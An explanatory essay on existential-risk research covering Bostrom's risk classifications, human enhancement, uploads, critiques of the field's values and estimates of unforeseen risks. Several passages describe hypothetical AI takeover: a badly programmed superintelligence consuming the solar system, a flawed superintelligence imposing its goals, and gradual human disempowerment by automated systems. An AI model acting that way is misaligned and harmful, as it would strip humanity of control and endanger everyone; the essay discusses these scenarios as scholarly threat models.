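# How Enhanced Humans and Superintelligent Machines Could Fail in Unforeseen Ways: The Analysis in Existential-Risk Research

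## Existential risk, human enhancement and superintelligence

Existential-risk research studies events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It became a distinct field around 2000, and much of it has always concerned technologies that its founders wanted people to build. One is human enhancement, the use of drugs, genes, implants or other means to raise human capacities above their present range. Another is machine superintelligence, an artificial intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Researchers ask how each could go wrong in ways its makers had not anticipated, and how to reason about such failures beforehand.

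### What makes a risk existential

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such an outcome is called an existential catastrophe, and it can leave everyone alive because the definition includes a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

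Bostrom arrived at the definition by sorting risks along two dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be personal, local or global. Intensity is how badly the members of the group fare. They can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills them, or cripples them so that they can never again live the sort of life they aspire to. The two dimensions give six cells, here with Bostrom's own examples:

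| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Fatal car crash |

The criteria for the top right-hand cell are strict. A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not meet them, because humanity could eventually recover. Nor would a limited nuclear war between India and Pakistan, although the harm could well be terminal for the cities attacked.

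A third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom means the best estimate people can make with the knowledge they have. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the decision-makers could not yet exclude the danger. By the same reasoning, a technology can pose an existential risk before anyone has shown that it could destroy anything, though this does not establish how large the risk is.

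Bostrom argues that societies cannot learn to cope with existential risks by trial and error, as they did with car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters. Those happened many times and left survivors who could learn from them. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or only people who could no longer repair the loss. People therefore have to take precautions, and pay for them, before such a catastrophe has ever happened. Bostrom adds that human fears and institutions developed around other kinds of disaster, and that markets tend to undersupply goods that benefit everyone on Earth.

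Bostrom restated the argument eleven years later in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He added that few institutions can consistently get their precautions right the first time, and that clumsy attempts may backfire, for instance when a government cites speculative dangers to justify aggression or an oppressive security apparatus.

Bostrom partly concedes a limit to this argument in a footnote. Even if we cannot learn from an existential catastrophe itself, we can sometimes learn from smaller events of the same kind. Small meteor impacts, for example, help astronomers estimate the odds of a large one. He saw no such precedent for most of the serious risks. It is an open question how much we can learn about them from a gene therapy with bad side effects or a misbehaving AI system.

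### Failure modes, posthumans, uploads and superintelligence

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system or plan goes wrong, described by its cause and its course. One failure mode of a car, for example, is that brake fluid leaks, the pedal sinks to the floor and the car does not stop. Engineers have a standard procedure called Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, which scores each mode on factors such as how often it occurs and how easily people can detect it. Writers on existential risk have borrowed the term but not the scoring. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state that their failure-mode analysis is conceptual and yields no numerical probability of extinction.

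Bostrom was more ambitious in 2002. One way to estimate humanity's chances, he proposed, is to give each failure mode a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one:

chance of success = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

The formula holds only if the list of modes is complete and no two modes can both occur. Nobody can be sure that the list is complete, and Bostrom included "something unforeseen" under every class of risk.

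An example of human enhancement would be a drug that gave healthy adults better recall than any untreated person has. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) also lists less exotic candidates, including genetic screening of embryos, drugs for concentration and wakefulness, and closer links between people and computers. It describes them as already available or likely within a few decades.

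Enhancement that goes far enough produces a posthuman. *Posthuman* (Greene, 2025) gives Bostrom's later definition of a posthuman as a being with at least one basic capacity (healthspan, cognition or emotion) well beyond the maximum that humans can reach without technology. A person still vigorous and clear-headed at 400 would qualify. Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* compares the gap between humans and posthumans to the one between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees cannot grasp human ambitions or philosophies, and humans may be just as unable to form a realistic idea of posthuman life. If so, the designers of radical enhancements would be working towards a condition they could not picture well enough to judge.

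An upload is a mind that runs on a computer as an emulation of a particular biological brain. Bostrom describes a three-step procedure for making one, which remains hypothetical. Technicians would first scan a brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron. Finally, they would run the result on a powerful computer. If this worked, the upload would have the person's memories and personality intact, and could live in a robot body or a virtual world. Transhumanists disagree about whether the original person would have survived.

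A system that far outdid the best scientists, strategists and negotiators at their own work would be a superintelligence. A chess program that beats every human player is not one, because it is better only at chess. An uploaded human mind might also become superintelligent if it ran faster, acquired more hardware and improved its own architecture. Human enhancement and machine superintelligence would then be hard to tell apart.

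### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men" and the title of a book on relativity by the philosopher John Earman.

A **bang** is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

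In a **crunch**, human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. This could happen if a religious or ecological movement came to govern the world, halted technological progress and used advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible. The result would be a lock-in, in which nobody could change the ruling values or institutions even if they proved mistaken.

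A **shriek** is a posthuman future that realises only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In this scenario, an upload enhances its own intelligence. Each smarter version is better at designing a still smarter successor, until this one mind is superhumanly intelligent while everybody else remains roughly where they were. It uses its lead to invent new technologies and to stop others from uploading, and from then on the world reflects the preferences of a single egoist.

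A **whimper** is a slower failure, in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually but irrevocably loses nearly all of what people value. Bostrom's main example is competition among minds that can copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spend resources on unproductive pursuits lose ground to those that don't, and eventually both the pursuits and the minds that cared about them disappear.

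In both shrieks and whimpers, the posthuman stage has arrived. The enhancement or the machine worked but led to a poor future, so this kind of failure need not involve any device breaking down. Bostrom also classifies risks by outcome rather than cause, so a flawed superintelligence appears on his list twice, as a bang if it exterminates humanity and as a shriek if it takes over and puts its faulty goals into effect.

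Bostrom's definition of the crunch includes technological arrest, in which the posthuman world proves too difficult to reach. By this definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe even if it lived comfortably at today's level of technology for as long as the Earth stayed habitable.

### The transhumanist origin of the field

Posthumanity became the standard because the people who drew up the list were transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. The movement had taken its modern form over the preceding years. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Scattered enthusiasts debated on the institute's mailing list. Early in 1998, Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association. According to the Journal of Ethics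 and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, they also founded that journal in 1998, as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Under a later name, it published Bostrom's paper on existential risks.

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential-risk studies as a unified field from that paper. Novelists had written about human extinction since the early nineteenth century, and scientists had warned of nuclear war and pesticides, but they mostly dealt with one threat at a time. According to Beard and Torres, people began to study these risks in general because transhumanists, by closely examining the benefits of the technologies they hoped for, came to see that the same technologies could do harm. For example, gene editing that might slow ageing might also help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

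In a much-discussed article in *Wired* in 2000, Bill Joy urged researchers to give up work on the most dangerous technologies. Bostrom considered the same evidence and recommended nearly the opposite. In the 2002 paper that catalogued the dangers, he wrote that an early superintelligence would help to reduce other risks, and he saw a strong case for pursuing the augmentation of human intelligence "as vigorously as possible". He acknowledged in a footnote that such enhancement would also make evil people better at being evil.

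This double role affects how far the catalogue can be trusted. Advocates of a technology have little reason to invent dangers for it, which is a reason to take their warnings seriously, but they do have a reason to count its absence as a disaster. Critics such as Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, therefore call the definition techno-utopian. Steve Fuller made the opposite complaint from within transhumanism. Writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, he found the idea "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity.

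### The revision of 2013

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom replaced the four classes with new ones defined in terms of technological maturity instead of posthumanity. Technological maturity is a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

| Class of 2013 | What happens | Nearest class of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang |
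| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Shriek, and whimper through competition |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | Whimper through outside attack |

Some of the changes go beyond terminology. Extinction no longer has to be sudden. A civilisation also counts as mature if it could easily develop radical enhancement and chooses not to use it, so abstaining is no longer a catastrophe by definition. But Bostrom maintains that it might be an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently shut itself off from any such transformation.

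Flawed realisation comes in two forms. In an unconsummated realisation, humanity has the technology but fails to put it to good use. In Bostrom's example, machines replace biological minds and form a rich and capable civilisation, but they lack consciousness, so arguably nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. In an ephemeral realisation, things go well at first and then degenerate because the initial arrangement is unstable. For instance, humanity might miss its last chance to form a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level) and split into factions that waste everything on rivalry.

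The revision also makes explicit which classes depend on a judgement of value. An observer could establish extinction or stagnation from the facts alone, but would need a view of what would have been worth having to call a future flawed or ruined. Most ways a successful enhancement or a working superintelligence could disappoint belong to these last two classes.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

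Bostrom measures catastrophes against the best attainable future, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki consider the condition in which people end up. They distinguish three endpoints for catastrophes that involve AI. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Irreversible collapse means that people survive, perhaps as scattered farming communities, but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost any meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and has no realistic way of regaining it. People could still be numerous and prosperous while automated systems made all the important decisions.

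Evidence that a process could cause one outcome, such as the collapse of the world's institutions, is not evidence that it could cause another, such as human extinction. Human populations live far apart and differ in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, so a process that destroyed those institutions would need some further mechanism to kill everyone. A claim that the damage would be permanent also needs its own argument, because a society that has not recovered by a given date may still recover later, and people who delegate decisions to machines can usually take them back.

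Disempowerment may also come about without any disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki build this into their arithmetic. Let E stand for reaching at least one of the three endpoints, and C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The last term includes a gradual loss of control in which no single event stands out. Anyone who estimates existential risk from disasters alone in effect sets that term to zero.

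The two schemes conflict over whether humanity would go extinct if, over some centuries, all people chose to become uploads or radically altered beings, until the last *Homo sapiens* died. By the biological criterion this is extinction, although Sienicki and Sienicki grant that anyone who accepts successors as a continuation of humanity would have to revise the classification. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life and not as a species, so by his definition this would not be extinction. He allows that such a change might be very desirable, depending on what people had turned into.

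## By what standard an enhanced future counts as a failure

Calling a surviving, advanced civilisation a failure requires a value judgement. Bostrom conceded this in 2002 about the scenarios he called "shrieks", saying that we cannot tell which scenarios qualify until we know what is "desirable". He added that some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations of that word.

Whether a future counts as a failure can depend on what we mean by "desirable", as one of Bostrom's examples shows. Many people alive today badly want not to die, and would like the chance to become posthuman. If a desirable future must include as many of them as possible, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now would be a disaster, barring a breakthrough in life extension or mass use of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). The same transition would be a success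 if it makes no difference who gets to live in the posthuman world. Bostrom leaves the question open.

Bostrom's definition counts technological arrest as a crunch, so he infers that without technology we would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster, and that we should therefore not blame technology for the risks it brings. The inference is valid, but it rests on his definition rather than on any fact about technology. Someone who thinks a simpler life without the technology is good enough can reject the conclusion without disputing any prediction.

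Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the possible definitions, and one of them shows exactly where the value judgement comes in. An event is an existential catastrophe if

E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − Eₓ)

Here E₁ is the expected value of the future before the event (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability), E₂ is the expected value after it, Eₓ is the expected value if humanity went immediately but painlessly extinct, and α is a large fraction below one. So the event must destroy a large part of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves assumes that extinction would be enormously bad, and grants that anyone who disagrees would need another benchmark.

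The formula specifies everything except how to value a future, so two people who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened.

### Four futures that divide opinion

Under Bostrom's definition, a world that stopped permanently at today's level of technology would count as a failure even if it lived on contentedly for a billion years. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a sustainable and equitable world in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which they expect many people to find unintuitive. The reason is the number of possible lives that such a world would forgo. They report Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation that turned the matter of our galactic supercluster into computers could run some 10³⁸ simulated conscious beings per century. If value is the sum of well-being, a billion good years on one planet are worth very little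 by comparison.

A defender could reply that two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad. But Bostrom also proposes a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. A person who followed this rule alone would have no reason to prefer the contented billion years to nuclear extinction. Bostrom says the rule is at best a prima facie suggestion, and this case is a good reason to treat it as no more than that.

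Whether stagnation counts as a failure also matters for policy today. The forum essay *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* argues that a global pause on AI research is risky because it makes stagnation more likely. This argument holds only if a pause has a real chance of becoming permanent.

Suppose a treatment lets a small elite live for a thousand years, but no one else can ever get it. Bostrom's definition does not require benefits to be shared fairly. This future could be excellent if only total well-being matters, provided the long-lived are happy and numerous enough, but it fails if a good future must give the people now alive a chance of posthuman life.

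Nicholas Agar, a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, warns of a further danger in such a division. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he writes that radically enhanced people might tyrannise the rest, and he later argued that they might have a moral case for doing so. We think it right to save a person from a burning building before a cat, because the person has the higher moral status. Beings whose moral insight far exceeded ours might have a higher status still, and could then justify sacrificing ordinary people for their important goals. The review of Agar's *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* answers that such beings might instead conclude that humans have treated animals badly, and treat us better than we treat them. There is no evidence for either prediction.

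In the third future, conscious successors have replaced humans and care about things that would mean nothing to us. Greaves holds that from an impartial point of view this need not be a catastrophe, as long as the successors have the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. Greaves adds in a footnote that even a takeover by machines without feelings might be acceptable if the machines went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that whether we ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, and that this in turn depends on what we value about humans. The successors can supply well-being if that is what we value, but their well-being is no substitute for the particular human attachments and pursuits we might value instead.

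A world government could end war and poverty, be impossible to bring down, and organise all life around a single ideal, such as religious contemplation. Bostrom would count this as a shriek if it realised only a very small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. He suggests that "mistaken religious or ethical convictions" might inspire such a regime, though its believers would deny that they were mistaken. Greaves's example of a totalitarian catastrophe is easier to condemn, because most people in it live in very poor conditions. If the citizens are comfortable, the objection has to rest on the value of variety or freedom, or on the claim that some other arrangement would have been far better for them.

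### Whose values are in the definition

Cremer and Kemp trace these verdicts to the "techno-utopian approach", which they say has dominated the field since its founding. It combines transhumanism with two other doctrines. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we ought to choose the option we expect to be best for the long-run future. Together, the three doctrines imply that failing to fill the future with flourishing posthumans is a loss on the scale of extinction.

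Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three views. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6% identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures show that the doctrines are minority positions, but they do not measure what the public thinks of permanent stagnation. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they worry that a small and increasingly influential group could commit everyone else to its own idea of which risks are worth taking.

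They propose separating the study of risk from the study of value. Scientists would investigate what could cause global catastrophes and human extinction. Philosophers, and eventually the public, would debate how bad extinction is and which kinds of society are good. This would clear up some confusions. For instance, journalists have repeatedly reported the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential catastrophe as though it were the chance of extinction.

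But the separation works less well for enhancement, because nobody can estimate the risk of a flawed realisation without first saying what the flaw would be. Greaves notes that the only purely descriptive definitions available equate existential catastrophe with premature extinction, and finds them too narrow.

### Losses from enhancement that works

Agar's challenge comes from the opposite direction. Bostrom worries about futures that fall short of posthuman possibilities, whereas Agar fears losing what is valuable in human life by realising them. He accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to the present human range. He rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog essay on *Humanity's End*, reconstructs his reasoning as follows:

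1. People should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what does not.
2. Experiences and ways of living that one species properly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who do not belong to the human species.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So people should not pursue radical enhancement.

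Philosophical Disquisitions supplies the first premise, which Agar leaves unstated. The conclusion still does not follow, because the fourth step is only that a loss *may* occur. Agar fills this gap with the precautionary principle. If a policy might lead to a particularly bad outcome, the principle requires its supporters to show that it will not. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that the principle is incomplete until someone specifies how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what remedy is due. Without such limits, the principle would also count against refusing enhancement, since people who die at eighty may also lose things they value.

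Agar's examples are more persuasive than the formal argument. The review of *Truly Human Enhancement* describes one about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue stored 700,000 games and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with an equally powerful chip in their brain could compete with it, but would miss the experience of developing a talent over many years. If everyone had the chip, there might be little point in playing. Agar accepts that superhuman intellects would be useful, for example in curing diseases, but he thinks activities can lose their intrinsic value even as the results improve. The reviewer replies that people that brilliant would presumably find new problems hard enough to challenge them.

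Enhanced people might not notice what they had lost. Agar compares radical enhancement to the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The victims keep their memories but can no longer love or feel ambition, and they are so pleased with the change that they try to convert everyone else. If enhancement altered people's values like this, their satisfaction afterwards would not show that it had succeeded. But the reviewer points out that Romans felt threatened by Christianity and segregationists by civil rights, so alarm beforehand is poor evidence of failure.

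Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, doubts that the idea of species gives Agar's case much support. Agar uses the biological concept, by which a species is a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. Radically long-lived people could still have children with everyone else, so they would belong to our species even if long life weakened their attachments or made them more afraid of death. Blackford also denies that humans share a rich set of values against which to measure the loss. If they do, those values may include a wish to exceed human limits. He is sympathetic to a radically enhanced future, but he agrees that we can choose only by the values we have now and recommends enhancing people gradually.

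### Doubts about progress

Some critics reject the assumption that a posthuman future would be an improvement. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, draws on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who argued in the 1940s that the Enlightenment had replaced old myths with universal ideas that were just as domineering. Højme regards transhumanist progress as one of these ideas, because it presupposes a single humanity with common values and a common destination, and distracts attention from the lives people actually lead. Højme asks us to imagine an asteroid six months from impact and a few spacecraft to escape on. The seats would probably go to the rich and well connected, yet Earth-originating intelligent life would have survived. The example supports a fair complaint about a standard that ignores who benefits, but it doesn't show that building the spacecraft would be wrong.

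In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) counts 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's 2002 catalogue, only one or two of which existed before 1945, and concludes that technology will have multiplied them at least twelvefold within a century. This is weak evidence, because anyone can change the count by splitting or merging categories. Verdoux also cites rising estimates of the probability of disaster, but the estimates come from different authors and cover periods of different lengths.

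Verdoux's historical argument, that enthusiasts count the problems technology solves and overlook those it created, is stronger. For example, one proposed defence against self-replicating nanorobots that devour the biosphere is a force of police nanorobots. If it worked, humanity would be about as safe as it was before anyone invented the first kind, and would have an expensive system to maintain. Verdoux adds that the inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the present look too good by comparing it with recent centuries. According to the anthropologist Mark Cohen, European townspeople between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-nourished and shortest-lived populations in history. Cohen found that health declined after people took up farming, and that for most people it recovered only in the twentieth century, if at all.

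Verdoux still endorses transhumanism. He thinks that banning the dangerous technologies would drive research underground and make it riskier, and he calls his position "rational capitulationism". One can therefore pursue enhancement without believing that history is a record of improvement. Bostrom's definition doesn't require that belief either, but it does require that the best futures lie well beyond the present human condition, and Verdoux's account of history is a reason not to assume this.

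### Keeping the options open

One reply to these critics is to leave open what a good future would contain. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the whole set of futures open to it. Greaves notes that Ord uses "humanity" broadly enough to include successors. Ord recommends that we first reduce the risks to a very low level, and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with our potential. The reason to wait is that we are probably wrong about something important. Højme reports Bostrom's argument that most philosophers must be mistaken, because no ethical theory has majority support among them.

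This changes the verdict on some of the four futures. The contented world is not a failure as long as its people could resume technological development if they wanted to. Long life for a few is tolerable if everyone else can still change the arrangement. The contemplative world government is a failure because nobody can ever leave it, however valuable contemplation may be. Replacement by successors remains hard to judge, because it permanently closes off a human future while perhaps opening many others.

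Cremer and Kemp doubt that Ord's definition is as neutral as it looks. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a catastrophe, but it is unclear why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. He also has people make their potential safe before they decide what it is, but they cannot know it is safe until they have decided. Some options also exclude others. A transhumanist may see slowing technology down as a risk, while someone else may see it as a precaution.

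Greaves's analysis points to a related problem with defining "potential" as the value of the best future still possible. By that definition, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would have destroyed hardly any potential, because the best future could still happen. To count it as a catastrophe, we have to consider how likely the various futures are and how good each would be, which again requires a theory of value. Keeping options open is still sensible when people disagree, but somebody has to decide which options are worth what we give up to keep them.

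The other main reply is that we can often do without a complete theory, because most of the listed scenarios are bad on nearly any view. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and that most people would agree to avoid extinction. Greaves observes that even those who doubt that extinction would be very bad are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. This agreement covers a superintelligence that kills everyone and an upload that seizes the world and makes its inhabitants miserable, but not a population that has lost love and ambition by enhancing itself and is delighted with the result.

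## What makes a failure unforeseen, and how likely such failures are

A failure is unforeseen if the people who could have acted on it did not recognise its kind, mechanism or severity.

The largest gap in foresight is a hazard that nobody has thought of. In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have left out nuclear weapons, because physicists discovered fission only in 1938. They would also have missed engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence, because genetic engineering dates from the 1960s and scientists began to discuss AI seriously only in the 1950s.

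In other cases people know that something is dangerous but not how it could cause the most harm. People debated from 1945 onwards whether nuclear weapons could end the world, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. In that scenario, smoke from burning cities rises high into the atmosphere and blocks enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from any explosion. Ord does not think it was misguided to fear extinction before this mechanism was known. Bostrom describes a smaller example from biology. Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive virus for pest control, and the result killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Biologists already knew that an altered virus could be dangerous, but the team did not expect this one to be.

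People can also know the mechanism and get one step of it wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and assumed that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7, which released tritium as well. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

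Finally, specialists may know of a danger that the people in charge ignore. Bostrom points out that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union happened even though observers had predicted it. Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that pathogens have escaped from laboratories far more often than most people realise, and that research that makes pathogens more dangerous has continued much as it did before Covid. Studying such dangers further would do little good, because someone still has to act on what specialists already know.

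A single hazard can pass through several of these stages. In *We May be Systematically Underestimating the Probability of Annihilation*, Torres (2015) recounts how people welcomed the car as the cure for the horse manure that was overwhelming large cities by the end of the nineteenth century. The car did what its buyers wanted, but it caused harm because so many people bought one. The possibility that human emissions could warm the planet dates back to 1896, but it gained scientific support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk in the 1980s. Torres suggests that many Americans have since known about the risk but pretended not to.

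Torres also considers dangers that human minds could never grasp. A dog in Hiroshima in August 1945 could not have understood what was about to happen, and people may be in the same position about some features of the universe. Torres concludes that we should raise our estimates of the probability of annihilation, whatever they are now. This does not follow. If there are facts we cannot conceive of, some may make us safer than we think, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the dangerous ones are more numerous.

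### The entry for "something unforeseen"

Each class in Bostrom's 2002 catalogue has a "something unforeseen" entry, which he describes as a catch-all. The catch-all hypothesis is the claim that something not on the list will happen. He ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, and put the catch-all seventh of eleven, below a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus but above natural disease and asteroid impact. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion.

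Bostrom's catch-all entry covers only hazards that nobody has foreseen. He left some hazards, such as supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and a gradual loss of human fertility, off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to end the world. He notes that they do not belong in the catch-all either, because people have foreseen them. By the same rule, a scenario leaves the catch-all as soon as anyone describes it, so all examples of unforeseen failures have to come from the past.

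This makes the category hard to test. If researchers describe a new way for gene editing to go wrong, they remove one failure from the catch-all, but they cannot tell how many remain. The category also causes trouble for Bostrom's formula for humanity's chances, which requires a probability for it. Bostrom can say less about this entry than any other, and he did not give it a number. He did write that it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, and presumably some of that was an allowance for things he had not thought of.

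### Two estimates

Few researchers have put a number on unforeseen risks. Dickens (2020), in *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, reports that when Thomas Rowe and Simon Beard surveyed estimates of existential risk in 2018, they found only one source that covered unknown risks. This was the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which lists "unknown consequences" among its twelve risks. Ord's book added a second estimate in 2020. Both estimates are for roughly the next hundred years.

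| Cause of catastrophe | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | between 0 and 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen or unknown | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Asteroid impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 770,000 |

Ord's figures are his best guesses after surveying the evidence on each risk. He says they are the right order of magnitude but that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 1% to 10% for unforeseen risks. The unforeseen figure covers only risks that people create, excluding those he could name. He groups nanotechnology, dystopias, aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments under "other anthropogenic risks", which he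 puts at 1 in 50. According to Dickens, Ord said in an interview that he did not rate unforeseen risks higher mainly because he expects humanity to make more effort to protect itself.

Pamlin and Armstrong use a different category. Vice quotes them describing it as an amalgamation of risks that each look extremely unlikely but together make up a significant part of the total. Their examples include a video game so addictive that people die rather than stop playing, and experiments that make animals more intelligent than humans. Somebody has already imagined these hazards, so Bostrom would not count them as unforeseen. The two estimates therefore cover different sets of risks, and Pamlin and Armstrong's is lower by a factor of about 33, even though it includes some imagined hazards.

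The sources agree more closely on how large the unknown risk is relative to other risks. Excluding AI, unknown consequences account for about three quarters of the risk that Pamlin and Armstrong quantify, and the corresponding share in Ord's table is more than a third. In both, the unknown is a larger threat than nuclear war and climate change combined. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found Ord's figure for unknown risks surprisingly high compared with those for nuclear war and climate change. Aird also doubts that anyone can know such probabilities to within a factor of three, and thinks that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain after years of research.

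When Ord revisited his estimates in February 2024, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen, and that it was unclear whether changes in pandemics and AI had raised or lowered those risks overall. None of the four had changed enough to alter his rounded numbers. He did not discuss unforeseen risks, so his 2020 estimate of 1 in 30 has not been updated.

No record of similar catastrophes exists to support either figure for unknown risks. *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that have been very rare or have never happened, which makes the whole subject deeply uncertain. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of extinction from AI are of little use to governments. If that is true of a hazard that many people study, a figure for hazards nobody has described deserves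 even less weight. Ord's 1 in 30 is best read as a judgement that unknown risks are too large to leave out.

### Whether the worst risks are still undiscovered

Dickens argues that both estimates may be too low. The argument extrapolates from Ord's table:

1. Natural hazards, which have been present throughout history, pose little risk.
2. Hazards that arose in the twentieth century, such as nuclear war, pose more.
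3. Hazards expected from technologies that do not yet exist, such as superintelligent AI, look worse still.
4. Technology will continue to advance.
5. So hazards that nobody has discovered yet may be worse than any on the list.

Some of these undiscovered hazards may already be possible, as nuclear winter was for almost forty years before scientists described it. Others will become possible only with new technology. Only the hazards that are already possible add to the danger in the near future. Dickens is at most 50% confident that the argument is correct.

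Ord's estimates depend much more on whether a technology has already arrived than on when people began to worry about it. Dickens also states the trend as a link between how recently people discovered a risk and how bad it appears, but AI and climate change don't fit that pattern. By Ord's dates, scientists were discussing artificial intelligence in the 1950s and did not widely recognise climate change as a risk until the 1980s, yet he rates AI a hundred times as dangerous as climate change.

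That fits another explanation, which Dickens considers and rejects, that all existential risks are small and people overestimate the ones they understand least. Ord notes that someone who knew only how violent an asteroid impact can be might think it a very plausible way for humanity to die out. Learning that humans have survived for 2,000 centuries lowers the estimate, but no such record exists for engineered pandemics or superintelligence. Ranking dozens of hazards by rough estimates makes the problem worse, because those at the top will tend to be the ones whose risk happened to be overestimated.

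Dickens replies that modern technology makes most of human history a poor guide, and that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. Those near misses are good evidence about nuclear war but much weaker evidence about the speculative hazards at the top of Ord's table, which produce the trend. One commenter on Dickens's essay takes a position in between. If humanity develops advanced AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology and comes through unharmed, people will have good reason to lower their estimates for later technologies too. That evidence does not exist yet, so a high estimate today could be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong.

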